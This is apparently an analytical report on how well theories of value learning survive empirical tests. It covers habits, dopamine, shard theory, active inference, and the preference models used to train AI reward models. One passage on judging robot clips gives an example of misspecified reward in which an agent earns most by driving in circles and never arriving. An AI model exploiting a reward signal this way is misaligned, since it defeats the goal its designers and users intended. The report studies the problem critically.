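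A habit that strengthens with repetition, whether or not the action is rewarded, can still help someone choose well if memory guided the choices they repeated. Suppose that habits for two buttons start at zero, and each press closes 10% of the gap between that button's habit strength and a maximum of 1. Someone tries the wrong button twice, then remembers the right one and presses it eight times. The habit for the wrong button now has a strength of $1-0.9^2=0.19$, and the habit for the right one $1-0.9^8=0.57$. The person therefore leans towards the right button even if they forget why they chose it.

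The value-learning account predicts that people become less likely to repeat a choice that failed, while the habit account predicts that they become more likely to repeat it. The difference should be clearest when there are too many pictures to remember, and in those blocks people did repeat their mistakes more than value learning can explain. This result shows that steady improvement with reward, which many researchers take as the mark of value learning, can come from something else. It doesn't show that people never learn values when rewards are uncertain, because these tasks have fixed right answers.

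Collins's argument relies on a rule that Stefano Palminteri, Valentin Wyart and Etienne Koechlin proposed in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2017). Under this rule, researchers should compare how well models fit and also run each fitted model by itself to see whether it produces the effect the experiment was about. A model that doesn't is wrong in an important way, even if it has the best score, because scores only rank the models being compared. Centaur's trouble with tasks it had to play alone is a failure of this kind.

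Reproducing people's behaviour in simulation does not guarantee that a model's parameters will transfer to other tasks. Eckstein and colleagues chose the model for each task partly by this test, and the parameters still failed to transfer.

Researchers now use automated searches to find models they haven't thought of. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes DisCo, which follows two earlier systems, CogFunSearch and GeCCo. A language model writes candidate models as short programs, and the system keeps the best ones and has the language model write variations on them. Candidates are scored with a measure related to the Akaike criterion, on which lower is better. The table gives average scores for people whose data the search had not used. Parameters were set on the first half of each person's choices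 and tested on the second half.

| Task | Best standard model | Search from scratch | Search starting from a standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 255.2 | 240.5 | 221.2 |
| Learning, with a best option that changes | 76.1 | 70.6 | 74.5 |

Guessing would score about 99 in the learning task, so the standard model captured most, but not all, of the pattern. Starting the search from that model made the search worse, although starting from a standard model helped greatly in the planning task. Some programs can score well by using a later outcome to "predict" an earlier choice, so DisCo scrambles the future data and rejects any program whose predictions change.

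These results show that the usual updating rules leave out something predictable. A better program may still contain learned values, so the results don't rule out that people use them. Because Kwon and colleagues tested each model on the same task it was derived from, we don't know whether its parameters would transfer to other tasks any better than those in the three-task study.

### From dopamine to values

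Even if dopamine neurons signal exactly the errors that temporal-difference learning predicts, it doesn't follow that past rewards built people's values. One reason is that an error signal can teach things other than value. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments in which researchers activated rats' dopamine neurons while the rats were learning which events follow which cues. The rats learned to connect the cues with the events that came next, including events with no value, but the cues themselves did not become valuable to them. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews other evidence that these signals support more than the learning of value. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that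 dopamine also prompts behaviour directly. If so, an animal's behaviour can change without the animal having learned a new value.

Another problem is that the error formula takes the reward $r_t$ as given. In an experiment with thirsty monkeys, the reward is obviously juice. But if a woman gives a kidney to a stranger, a modeller can say that she found giving it rewarding, and if she had kept it, the modeller could have said that she found keeping it rewarding. Unless someone specifies in advance what counts as a reward, the bold claim is consistent with anything a person does.

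There is also direct evidence that wanting can change without new rewards. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge trained rats to associate a lever with a squirt of painfully salty water, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although salt had never been pleasant for them. A value built up only from past rewards would have kept them away. A theory of value for rats therefore needs some way for the body's current needs to change what the animal wants.

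### Shard theory and inherited values

In 2022, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward a detailed version of the bold claim, called shard theory. A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards created and particular situations trigger. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary by CHAI, Turner's research centre at the time, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Eventually the person has a "friendship-shard" that pushes them to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby. Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes the wider aim as explaining how the pattern of rewards shapes what people and AI systems come to value.

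Shard theory implies that values depend on context, so someone might ruin a good suit to save a child drowning in front of them but never send money to save one far away. It also implies that people care about the things that led to reward, such as a friend, rather than reward itself, so most would refuse to spend their lives attached to a machine that stimulates their reward system. Both implications seem right, but both patterns were familiar long before the theory appeared in 2022, so it explains them without having predicted them. It also has no equation for how strong a shard becomes or how competing shards determine a choice.

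A researcher could still test the context claim. For example, they could pay a random half of a group to cooperate with partners in one online game, stop the payments, and measure cooperation a month later in that game and in a very different one. Shard theory suggests that the paid half will cooperate more than the unpaid half, but mainly in the first game. If the increase is the same in both games, the rewards have built a general taste for cooperation, which is harder to reconcile with values that depend on context. The researcher would have to register in advance how large a difference counts.

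Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that the theory gives genes too small a role. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he points out that many values are heritable, including moral, religious and political ones. Heritability is the share of the differences among people in some population that goes with genetic differences. A rough estimate comes from comparing twins:

$$h^2 \approx 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

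Miller gives a heritability for political values close to 40%, which is about what you would get if identical twins' views correlated at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.4. He adds that the heritability of many traits rises as people grow up, while the family they grew up in usually explains little. If genes supplied only a few simple rewards that everyone shares, and everything else came from experience, he would expect genes to matter less with age.

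Pope replied that shard theory isn't a blank-slate theory and doesn't predict any particular level of heritability. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait. Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, argued that if people inherit different reward systems, we should expect heritability to rise with age. A girl whose reward system makes authoritarian ideas appealing won't become an authoritarian if she never hears any. By adulthood she will have met more people and read more, so she is more likely to have found the ideas that suit her. Byrnes also thinks the reward system itself changes during development, for example at puberty.

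He has a good answer to the argument about age, and a high heritability doesn't show that genes specify a value directly. Byrnes notes that nobody has a separate gene for each of the thousands of things they like. But the replies make the theory compatible with almost any heritability short of complete genetic control, so twin studies can't do much to support it either. Researchers could check one implication of Byrnes's account, that genes should matter less for a value where people have little chance to encounter it, and more once they do. Confirming this would not single out shard theory, because behaviour geneticists already explain rising heritability by saying that people seek out surroundings that suit their inherited temperament, an explanation that works whether or not reward shapes their values.

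## The record of predictive processing

Reinforcement learning models take reward as given and describe how people learn to get it. Active inference, the form of predictive processing that covers choice, has no separate quantity for reward. It treats a person's wants as part of what they expect, and predicts that they will choose the action with the least expected free energy. The part of expected free energy that describes wants can be fitted to almost any choice, but a test can show the part that describes information to be wrong.

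### Preferences plus information

The earlier formula divided expected free energy into risk and ambiguity. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) gives the form that studies of choice mostly use, which is equivalent if people update their beliefs correctly:

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid a)}\bigl[\ln P^*(o)\bigr] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid a)}\Bigl[D_{KL}\bigl[q(s\mid o,a)\,\|\,q(s\mid a)\bigr]\Bigr]$$

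Here $a$ is an action, $o$ its outcome, $s$ a hidden state of the world and $P^*$ the preference distribution. The first term is low when the person expects outcomes they prefer. The second is the information gain, the average amount by which the outcome will change their beliefs about $s$. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits.

Suppose someone chooses between two restaurants. The familiar one serves a good meal 60% of the time. The new one is either a good restaurant, where 90% of meals are good, or a bad one, where 10% are. The person thinks these two possibilities are equally likely. Their preference distribution puts 0.8 on a good meal and 0.2 on a bad one.

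| | Familiar restaurant | New restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good meal | 60% | 50% |
| Average log preference | −0.778 | −0.916 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.368 |
| Expected free energy | 0.778 | 0.548 |

One meal at the new restaurant would move the person's confidence that it is good from 50% to either 90% or 10%, a gain of 0.368 nats of information. The softmax rule gives a 47% chance that the person tries the restaurant based on preferences alone, and a 56% chance when the information gain is included.

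### Utility under another name

If nothing is left to learn, only the preference term remains. A modeller can then choose any utility function $u$ and set

$$\ln P^*(o) = \beta\,u(o) - c$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The preference term for each option becomes $\beta$ times its expected utility, minus $c$. Since $c$ is the same for every option, it cancels in the softmax rule, which leaves the softmax model of expected utility from the start of the report. The two models give the same probability for every choice, so no experiment on choices can favour one over the other.

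### The complete class theorem

Beliefs give the modeller even more freedom than preferences do. Suppose the person stays with the familiar restaurant, contrary to the prediction. The modeller can say that the person thought the new one had only a 20% chance of being good. Its expected free energy would then be 1.00, and staying would be the better choice.

The complete class theorem, a result in statistics, shows that such a move is nearly always available. As Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) describe the theorem in *What is value*, any admissible way of making decisions is optimal for at least one combination of prior beliefs and costs, and possibly for several. (A way of deciding is admissible if no other does at least as well in every situation and better in some.) So if someone avoids new restaurants, we can't tell from that choice alone whether they hate bad meals or expect them,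 and only the hatred is a fact about their values.

A claim that active inference "fits" someone's behaviour is therefore weak evidence for the theory if the modeller was free to pick the beliefs. *Computational psychiatry* concedes that the theorem could be read as permitting Bayesian "just so" stories about choice, but finds it useful for describing each patient by the beliefs that would make their behaviour optimal. That may be a good way to measure differences between people, but it assumes the theory instead of testing it. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) goes further and says that whether such a description matches what happens inside is "a question that cannot be answered".

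The theorem doesn't make every fitted model trivial. A model with five parameters can't imitate every possible set of beliefs, so it may fit badly. But a bad fit counts only against those five parameters.

### The dark room

A well-known objection is that a creature trying to avoid surprise would find a dark room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of that name, quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must have some purpose beyond reducing surprise.

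*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the standard reply that surprise depends on what the animal's own model predicts. Evolution and experience have given most animals a model in which they are fed, watered and moving about. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.01 to sitting hungry in the dark and 0.04 to each of twenty different scenes outside. Staying in the dark room then has a surprise of 4.6, while going outside has a surprise of only 3.2, even though the animal can't tell which scene it will meet.

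This answers the objection, but the theory predicts little until someone specifies the model. It would also fit an animal that spent its life in a dark burrow, since that animal would have a model that predicts burrows. To predict which animals will go outside, we need to know what they expect before we see what they do, perhaps from measurements of how much food and water their bodies need.

Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the theory, largely agrees. He distinguishes active inference models from the free-energy principle behind them, according to which anything that keeps existing will look as if it is minimising surprise. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) write in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that the principle "is not falsifiable as a mathematical statement". They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which isn't enough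 on its own to work out how to throw a ball. But a researcher who commits to a specific model of what someone believes and prefers has a falsifiable theory.

That position is consistent, but if a failed model doesn't count against the principle, a successful one shouldn't count for it either. Supporters don't always accept this consequence.

### The price of information

The formula does make one commitment that expected utility doesn't, which is that one nat of information makes up for exactly one nat of lost preference. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) points out that researchers had often added an information bonus to a reward formula just to encourage exploration, whereas here the bonus comes from the formula itself. If the modeller can't adjust the bonus, it may turn out too large or too small.

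In practice, modellers can often adjust the exchange rate by changing the preferences they assume. If the restaurant-goer's preference distribution gave a good meal a probability above about 97.5%, the poorer odds at the new restaurant would outweigh the information, and they would stay with the familiar one. A modeller who estimates preferences from the same exploratory choices can therefore fit both keen explorers and people who never explore. A proper test would estimate the preferences and the consistency of choice from one set of choices, then use those estimates unchanged to forecast choices that offer different amounts of information.

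One prediction about described lotteries holds whatever the person's preferences are. The person can learn only which prize comes up, so the information gain is the entropy of the prizes. The entropies for the 1979 Allais choices are as follows.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice (a sure 2,400 is option 1) | 0 | 0.686 |
| Second choice (34% or 33% chance of a prize) | 0.641 | 0.634 |

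The preference terms favour option 1 by the same amount $D$ in both choices, for the reason given in the section on expected utility. Option 1's total advantage is therefore $D-0.686$ in the first choice and $D+0.007$ in the second. Whatever people prefer, and however consistently they choose, more of them should take option 1 in the second choice than in the first. But 82% took it in the first and 17% in the second.

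So the information term makes the prediction worse than that of expected utility, which predicts equal shares. If nobody expected to learn anything because the money was hypothetical, the information term drops out and the theory is softmax expected utility again, which also fails. The only other defence is to assume that people dislike information about prizes, which gives up the fixed exchange rate.

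Another test would use information that has no later use. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* argues that minimising expected free energy approximates the best strategy for an agent that only wants reward, since such an agent also explores when the knowledge will bring it more reward later. The two approaches should therefore be hard to tell apart in most learning tasks. They differ clearly when someone is leaving town tomorrow. A pure reward-seeker would have their last dinner at the familiar restaurant, while the formula above still gives the new one its full 0.368 nats.

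Published versions of the information term also differ. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) analyses an influential version in which maximising the term doesn't always promote exploration. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* uses simulations to show that curiosity about the current situation and curiosity about how the world works can lead to opposite choices.

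### Snacks and colours

In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested whether people like uncertain prizes for their own sake. They asked 20 students to arrive hungry and make 300 choices between lotteries. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely, and the students would receive a snack from one of the lotteries they chose. Active inference predicts that when two lotteries' snacks are about equally appealing on average, people will favour the lottery with more snacks because its entropy is higher.

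After allowing for how much each student liked the snacks, 14 of the 20 students significantly favoured more uncertain lotteries, and three significantly avoided them. The researchers then compared full models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters more heavily than the Akaike criterion does. In the table, scores closer to zero are better.

| How consistently people choose | Active inference | Expected utility |
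|---|---|---|
| Estimated for each person | −4,680 | −4,957 |
| Same fixed value for everyone | −5,171 | −5,167 |

Active inference scored better than the other model only when the modeller estimated each person's consistency. In that case, one student accounted for about two thirds of its lead, although it also scored better for 14 of the other 19 students. Both models were scored on the same choices used to infer the students' preferences, so the scores measure penalised fit rather than forecasting accuracy.

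In a second experiment, 19 people chose between sets of one to four colours and then saw one colour from their set. They tended to pick sets with more colours, although the colours were worth nothing. This is better evidence that people are interested in information they can't use, because expected utility theory does not obviously predict it. But people may simply enjoy variety, and a modeller could give variety a utility. Schwartenbeck and colleagues accept that a utility model could account for the effect this way, but argue that their model has the advantage of requiring it.

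### Exploring for money

The best-known comparison with reinforcement learning uses a task with two choices. The first leads to one of two places, the expected one 70% of the time and the other 30%. The second, made there, may bring a reward, with odds that drift over time. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, reanalysed four existing datasets. The reinforcement learning model combined habit-like learning from rewards with planning, but had no bonus for gaining information.

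The table shows the estimated share of people whom active inference described better than the rival did.

| Dataset | People | By the Akaike criterion | By BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets | 24 | 86% | 82% |
| Spaceships | 21 | 89% | 87% |
| Online | 197 | 43% | 68% |
| Electric shocks | 36 | 41–50% | 65–66% |

Active inference wins clearly in the two smallest datasets. In the others, the winner depends on how heavily one penalises parameters. Participants in the carpet and spaceship versions received a fuller explanation of the task and planned more.

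These wins are little evidence about the exchange rate, because Gijsen and colleagues estimated it for each person. Their parameter $\lambda$ sets how strongly someone prefers a reward to no reward, as a gap of $2\lambda$ nats. $\lambda$ could range from 0, where only information matters, to 10. Someone at 10 needs 20 times as much information as someone at 0.5 to give up the same chance of a reward. Most people's estimates were below 1 or close to 10, and about half of the participants seemed sensitive to information.

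The models also differed in how they learned. The active inference model tracked its uncertainty about each option and gradually forgot options it hadn't tried, while the other model stored a single value for each. In the two datasets where active inference did better, its advantage for a given person correlated strongly with how much that person planned (0.71 and 0.63) and less strongly with $\lambda$ (−0.35 and −0.45). When Gijsen and colleagues ran the fitted model by itself, it showed some of the exploration seen in people, but less of it. They call the work a proof of principle.

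In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), 25 people completed 120 trials of a task in which they searched a forest for apples, while the researchers recorded their brain activity. One path always gave 6 apples. The other gave between 0 and 12, averaging 9.6 on good days and 2.4 on bad ones. For one apple, a ranger would tell them which kind of day it was. People nearly always asked the ranger, and active inference had a better Bayesian information criterion than two reinforcement learning models.

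But asking the ranger was also the best way to get apples. Without asking, either path gives 6 on average. Someone who asks can take the risky path on good days and the safe path on bad ones, for an average of 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after giving up one apple to ask. A planner who cared only about apples and knew the odds would therefore ask every time. Zhang and colleagues estimated separate weights for reward and for two kinds of information, so the exchange rate between reward and information was fitted to the data rather than set in advance. Electrical activity in the brain during both choice stages correlated more strongly with expected free energy than with reward alone, but they had calculated expected free energy using those fitted weights.

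Gijsen and colleagues describe an experiment by Horvath and colleagues that separated the two motives. It withheld information about rewards on some trials, so that people could earn without learning. People were sensitive to information. Fixing the exchange rate before such an experiment would test whether they are as sensitive as the formula requires.

None of the three studies reports a preregistered forecast or a score on held-out choices. They also concern snacks, colours, small payments and electric shocks, so even a clear success would provide little evidence about values such as loyalty or fairness.

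### Neurons in a dish

The theory's most impressive forecast is about rat neurons. In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) grew cortical neurons on a grid of electrodes and stimulated them at 32 points. Two hidden on-off signals controlled the stimulation. Half of the points followed the first signal 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, and the other half did the reverse. Over 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first signal and others mainly to the second.

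The researchers inferred the network's implicit model from the first ten sessions. They then calculated how its connections should change in the other 90 sessions if it was reducing its free energy. Across 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the researchers could predict more than 80% of the responses in the final session. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted the learning, as the theory predicted for a network with the wrong prior beliefs about how often the signals are on.

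However, the "observed" connection strengths are estimates from the same kind of network model. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* also shows mathematically that every network in that class reduces free energy. The experiment therefore mainly supports the claim that these cells belong to the class and follow its learning rule, which a biologist could accept without mentioning free energy.

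It bears even less on what people value, because the cells made no choices and had no preferred outcomes. They reduced variational free energy, which measures how well a model accounts for signals already received, whereas choices depend on expected free energy.

### Values as prediction error

Some researchers go beyond predicting choices and try to say what value is. In their 2012 paper, Friston and colleagues propose that value is the evidence a person's experiences provide for that person's model of the world, so a valuable outcome is one the model makes probable. They count it as an advantage that prior beliefs can produce behaviour no value function can, such as the looping movements of handwriting. For a forecaster this is a drawback, because the proposal rules out even less than utility does.

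Some writers on AI alignment suggest that feeling good or bad is a signal of prediction error, like the signal in a thermostat when the room is colder than its setting. But when the room stays at 16 degrees, a thermostat set to 20 turns on the heating rather than changing its "prediction", so the setting works as a goal. People need both goals and predictions, and the two can lead to opposite actions. A farmer who predicts rain leaves the sprinklers off, while one who wants rain but doesn't expect it turns them on. If the proposal allows any prediction to be a fixed setting, it doesn't rule out any particular value.

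Taken literally, the idea that prediction errors feel bad does rule something out. An unexpected present could never be more welcome than the same present expected. Sumiya and Katahira (2020), in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, turn a milder version into a model in which surprise of either sign lowers the value of an outcome. In a simple form,

$$\text{value} = r - d\,|r - Q|$$

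where $r$ is the reward, $Q$ is what the person expected and $d$ is how much they dislike surprise. With $d=0.2$, a reward of 10 is worth 10 to someone who expected it and 8.8 to someone who expected 4. The model predicts that people will avoid options that often surprise them, even when those options pay as well on average. Schwartenbeck's students mostly preferred the less predictable snacks, which points the other way, although they were choosing from descriptions and not learning from rewards.

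Habits don't show whether people value predictability, because someone who orders the same dish every week may like knowing what to expect, or may have tried the whole menu and found the best dish. A restaurant could separate these explanations by offering a regular customer a choice between a dull dish they can count on and a random pick from several they like equally well. If they value predictability, they should sometimes take the dull dish.

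Another proposal is that people acquire most of their values as verbal concepts, which the brain learns by predicting language in roughly the way a language model does. This would explain how someone can come to care about justice without ever being rewarded for it. It implies that changing what people hear and read should change what they value, even if their rewards stay the same. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to different reading for several months and measuring, before and after, how much money they give up to treat a stranger fairly. The researcher would have to use the proposal to predict the size of the change in advance, since almost any theory is consistent with reading having some influence.

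## Testing the assumptions AI systems use to learn values

Most AI systems that learn what people value assume that people choose by the softmax rule. AI researchers call this assumption Boltzmann rationality. For a choice between two options, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are hidden scores, or rewards.

Developers use this model to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score answers so that the formula reproduces the comparisons. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. If the formula misdescribes how people choose, the chatbot may learn the wrong goal.

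### What perfect prediction can't settle

Suppose a woman takes tea instead of coffee every morning. She may prefer tea and choose what she prefers. She may prefer coffee and choose what she likes less. Or she may have no preference and take the cup on the left, which is always tea. Each explanation combines a set of values with a way of choosing, and all three predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour. The pair is compatible with the person's behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. Every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, the planner might produce $\pi$ whatever the rewards are.

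Armstrong and Mindermann find that some absurd pairs are among the simplest, so preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. One absurd pair gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, so every blunder counts as what the person wanted. A realistic pair needs a longer program because it has to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and how strongly for wine.

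Every realistic pair also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and tries not to get it. In the softmax rule, this only takes two minus signs:

$$\beta V = (-\beta)(-V)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system can already predict everything a person will do, so more data wouldn't help it learn what the person values. They conclude that it also needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

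Forecasts can still test a pair once a designer has committed to it. If the designer assumes that people choose by softmax, with one fixed score for each option, that assumption rules out some patterns of choice.

### A test with three options

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Under the softmax rule, odds multiply along such a chain, as in the earlier 3-to-1 and 2-to-1 example, so log-odds add up:

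$$\ln\frac{P(A\text{ over }C)}{P(C\text{ over }A)} = 0.99+0.99 = 1.99$$

People should therefore prefer A to C 88% of the time. This forecast requires no refitting and no comparisons of A with C.

Suppose people compare each pair 400 times, and A beats C in only 75% of the comparisons. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points for the forecast and 2.2 for the observed share, which combine to 2.7. The forecast was off by 13 points, about five standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

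The miss doesn't tell us which part of the model is wrong. The table shows two other ways in which people might choose.

| How people choose | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| Half the answers are coin tosses, the rest follow Bradley–Terry | 73% | 73% | 75% |
| Three equal groups rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB | 67% | 67% | 33% |

In the second row, each answer has a fixed score, and people who aren't guessing prefer A to B and B to C 96% of the time. Guesses made by coin toss keep every percentage below 75.1%, so only the response rule is wrong. In the third row, each person is consistent but the totals form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about pooling different people's preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of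 Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can match every majority preference only if there are no such cycles.

A designer who finds a cycle may want to know which groups of people produced it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a result showing that pairwise comparisons can't reveal this, but rankings of three or more answers can.

Failing to find a cycle is weak evidence that there isn't one. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) proposes a test that assumes the order is inconsistent until the data rule this out. Suppose that in 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 55 times, B beats C 55 times and A beats C 60 times. These results contain no cycle, but they score 2.0 on the test, and passing at the 5% level requires more than 4.23. The earlier example, with 400 comparisons per pair and results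 of 73%, 73% and 75%, scores about 105. Those data confirm the order A, B, C even though they contradict Bradley–Terry.

### Votes on chatbot answers

On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by their Bradley–Terry scores. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the adding rule on 1.8 million of these votes. From results against the same opponents, the rule predicted that Meta's Llama 3 70B would beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of the votes that weren't ties. The larger model won 64.7% of 7,797 such votes.

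The same thing happened with other related models. When people voted between two versions of one model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times as large as the scores implied, relative to votes between unrelated models. For two sizes of one generation, they were 1.26 times as large. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% chance of winning to 76%. One likely reason is that similar answers differ in only a few details, so people can easily see which is better.

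This clearly violates the exact rule, but Bradley–Terry is still a good approximation for ranking. Correcting for family relationships moved no model by more than three places in the ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues learned a correction from older votes and applied it unchanged to newer models, they couldn't tell whether it improved forecasts of who would win. They also point out that Arena gives a model one score for all questions, while a reward model scores a single answer to a single question, so reward models may not have the same problem.

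Errors like these can matter more when options are close. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are almost equally good from those that are hard because the important difference is difficult to see. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as near ties. In the following invented example, A is the best answer but is worded differently from B and C. B and C are worded similarly, so a mistake in C stands out when people compare the two.

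| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 53 to 47 |
| A against C | 55 to 45 |
| B against C | 73 to 27 |

Option A beats both other options. But when every pair gets the same number of votes, Bradley–Terry ranks options by total wins, so B comes first with 120, ahead of A with 108. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to prefer B, even though the majority was right in every comparison. Xing proves that such reversals can happen and finds a stronger cyclic pattern in Arena votes than chance would produce.

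Inconsistent answers may be most common on questions where values matter most. In the data behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, cycles and conflicting answers cluster in the most subjective and contentious quarter of comparisons. Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports on three AI judges, which gave cyclic answers between 4.7% and 15.3% of the time.

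### What people reward when they judge behaviour

Some systems learn from people's comparisons of short clips, for example of a robot moving. Designers usually assume that people judge a clip by the total reward earned during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared this assumption with one based on regret. In their paper, regret isn't a feeling but the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible play:

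$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \bigl[\text{reward during the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\bigr]$$

Here $V^*$ is the most reward anyone could still earn from a given position. Suppose a delivery van starts ten moves from its destination, loses 1 for each move, and earns 50 for arriving. Then $V^*(\text{start})$ is 40.

| Clip | Reward during the clip | $V^*$ at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
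| Two moves towards the destination | −2 | 42 | 0 |
| Two moves away from it | −2 | 38 | 4 |

If people judge by total reward, they should split evenly between the clips. If they judge by regret and follow the softmax rule with $\beta=1$, 98% should prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues taught people the payoffs in a task like this and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. On held-out answers, the regret model gave people's actual preferences an average probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing. Both models left most of the variation unexplained. The held-out answers came from the same task, so this comparison doesn't show whether the regret model would also do better on other tasks.

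Total reward has a worse problem. A system could forecast every preference correctly and still learn to drive in circles. If we add 2 to the reward for every move, two clips of the same length keep the same difference in total reward, so the model's predictions don't change. But the van now earns 1 for each move, so it earns the most by never arriving.

The regret model also has a weakness. As *SP3O* (2026) points out, it assumes that people know or can estimate the best possible play. People may also care about something that neither model includes, such as whether a high-scoring movement looks clumsy. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers could see each clip's total reward, but in one kind of comparison most of them chose the clip with less.

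The way researchers ask questions also affects which model fits. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that people's answers moved towards whichever measure the screen displayed, total reward or regret. Training people to use either measure had a similar effect. The training in total reward carried over to a different task, but the training in regret did not. Designers can therefore make their assumption more accurate by changing the questions, but they need to test it again whenever the task changes.

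### How a wrong bias becomes a wrong value

Suppose a man chooses exactly as prospect theory predicts, with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters. He values an 80% chance of $100 at about $57. A system that assumes expected utility with a power curve will fit this with an exponent of 0.39 and infer that a second $100 is worth only 31% as much to him as the first. His value function actually makes it worth 84% as much. If the system decides how much extra work he should accept, it may turn down jobs he would want.

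Testing a forecast about a different gamble would expose the error. With the same exponent, the system predicts that he will value a 10% chance of $100 at 29 cents, but he values it at about $15.

The softmax rule treats mistakes as random, so if someone makes the same mistake every day, the system takes it as strong evidence of what they want. A mistake may also come from a false belief. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a man who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it.

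### Reward models on unfamiliar tasks

If a reward model has learned what people value, it should predict their judgements on kinds of task its training didn't cover. The results from 2025 and 2026 are mostly discouraging.

The accuracy of reward models varies greatly with the kind of judgement. They reach 95% on a standard test of safety, factual errors and following instructions, according to *Beyond Correctness* (2025). On 1,800 pairs of texts that differed in subjective writing quality, ordinary reward models did little better than guessing. Models that wrote out their reasoning first reached 81.8% on these pairs, although their accuracy also varied widely between genres.

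*DualEval* (2026) reports how often two reward models predicted which answer a person had preferred.

| Kind of question | Comparisons | Public model | Private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57% | 74% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 71% | 88% |
| General | 376 | 60% | 74% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 66% | 72% |

The public model's 57% on coding, from 195 comparisons, is only just distinguishable from guessing. Harder tests lower the scores further. In *RMGAP* (2026), the best conventional reward model chose correctly between two chat answers 73% of the time. When the models had to pick the best of several answers, accuracy was 56% for chat, 45% for writing and 42% for reasoning.

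These differences may reflect how hard each kind of task was rather than how unfamiliar it was, so tests that hold out whole domains are more informative. *RM-OPD* (2026) describes a reward model trained in three specialist domains. The training raised the model's accuracy on ordinary chat only from 59.4% to 61.0%, and on one creative-writing test the model did worse than one trained by a rival method. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested a model trained to predict whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. On unfamiliar sets of tasks, it did no better than a version without that training. Because the model predicts success rather than human preference, this result is only indirect evidence about learning values.

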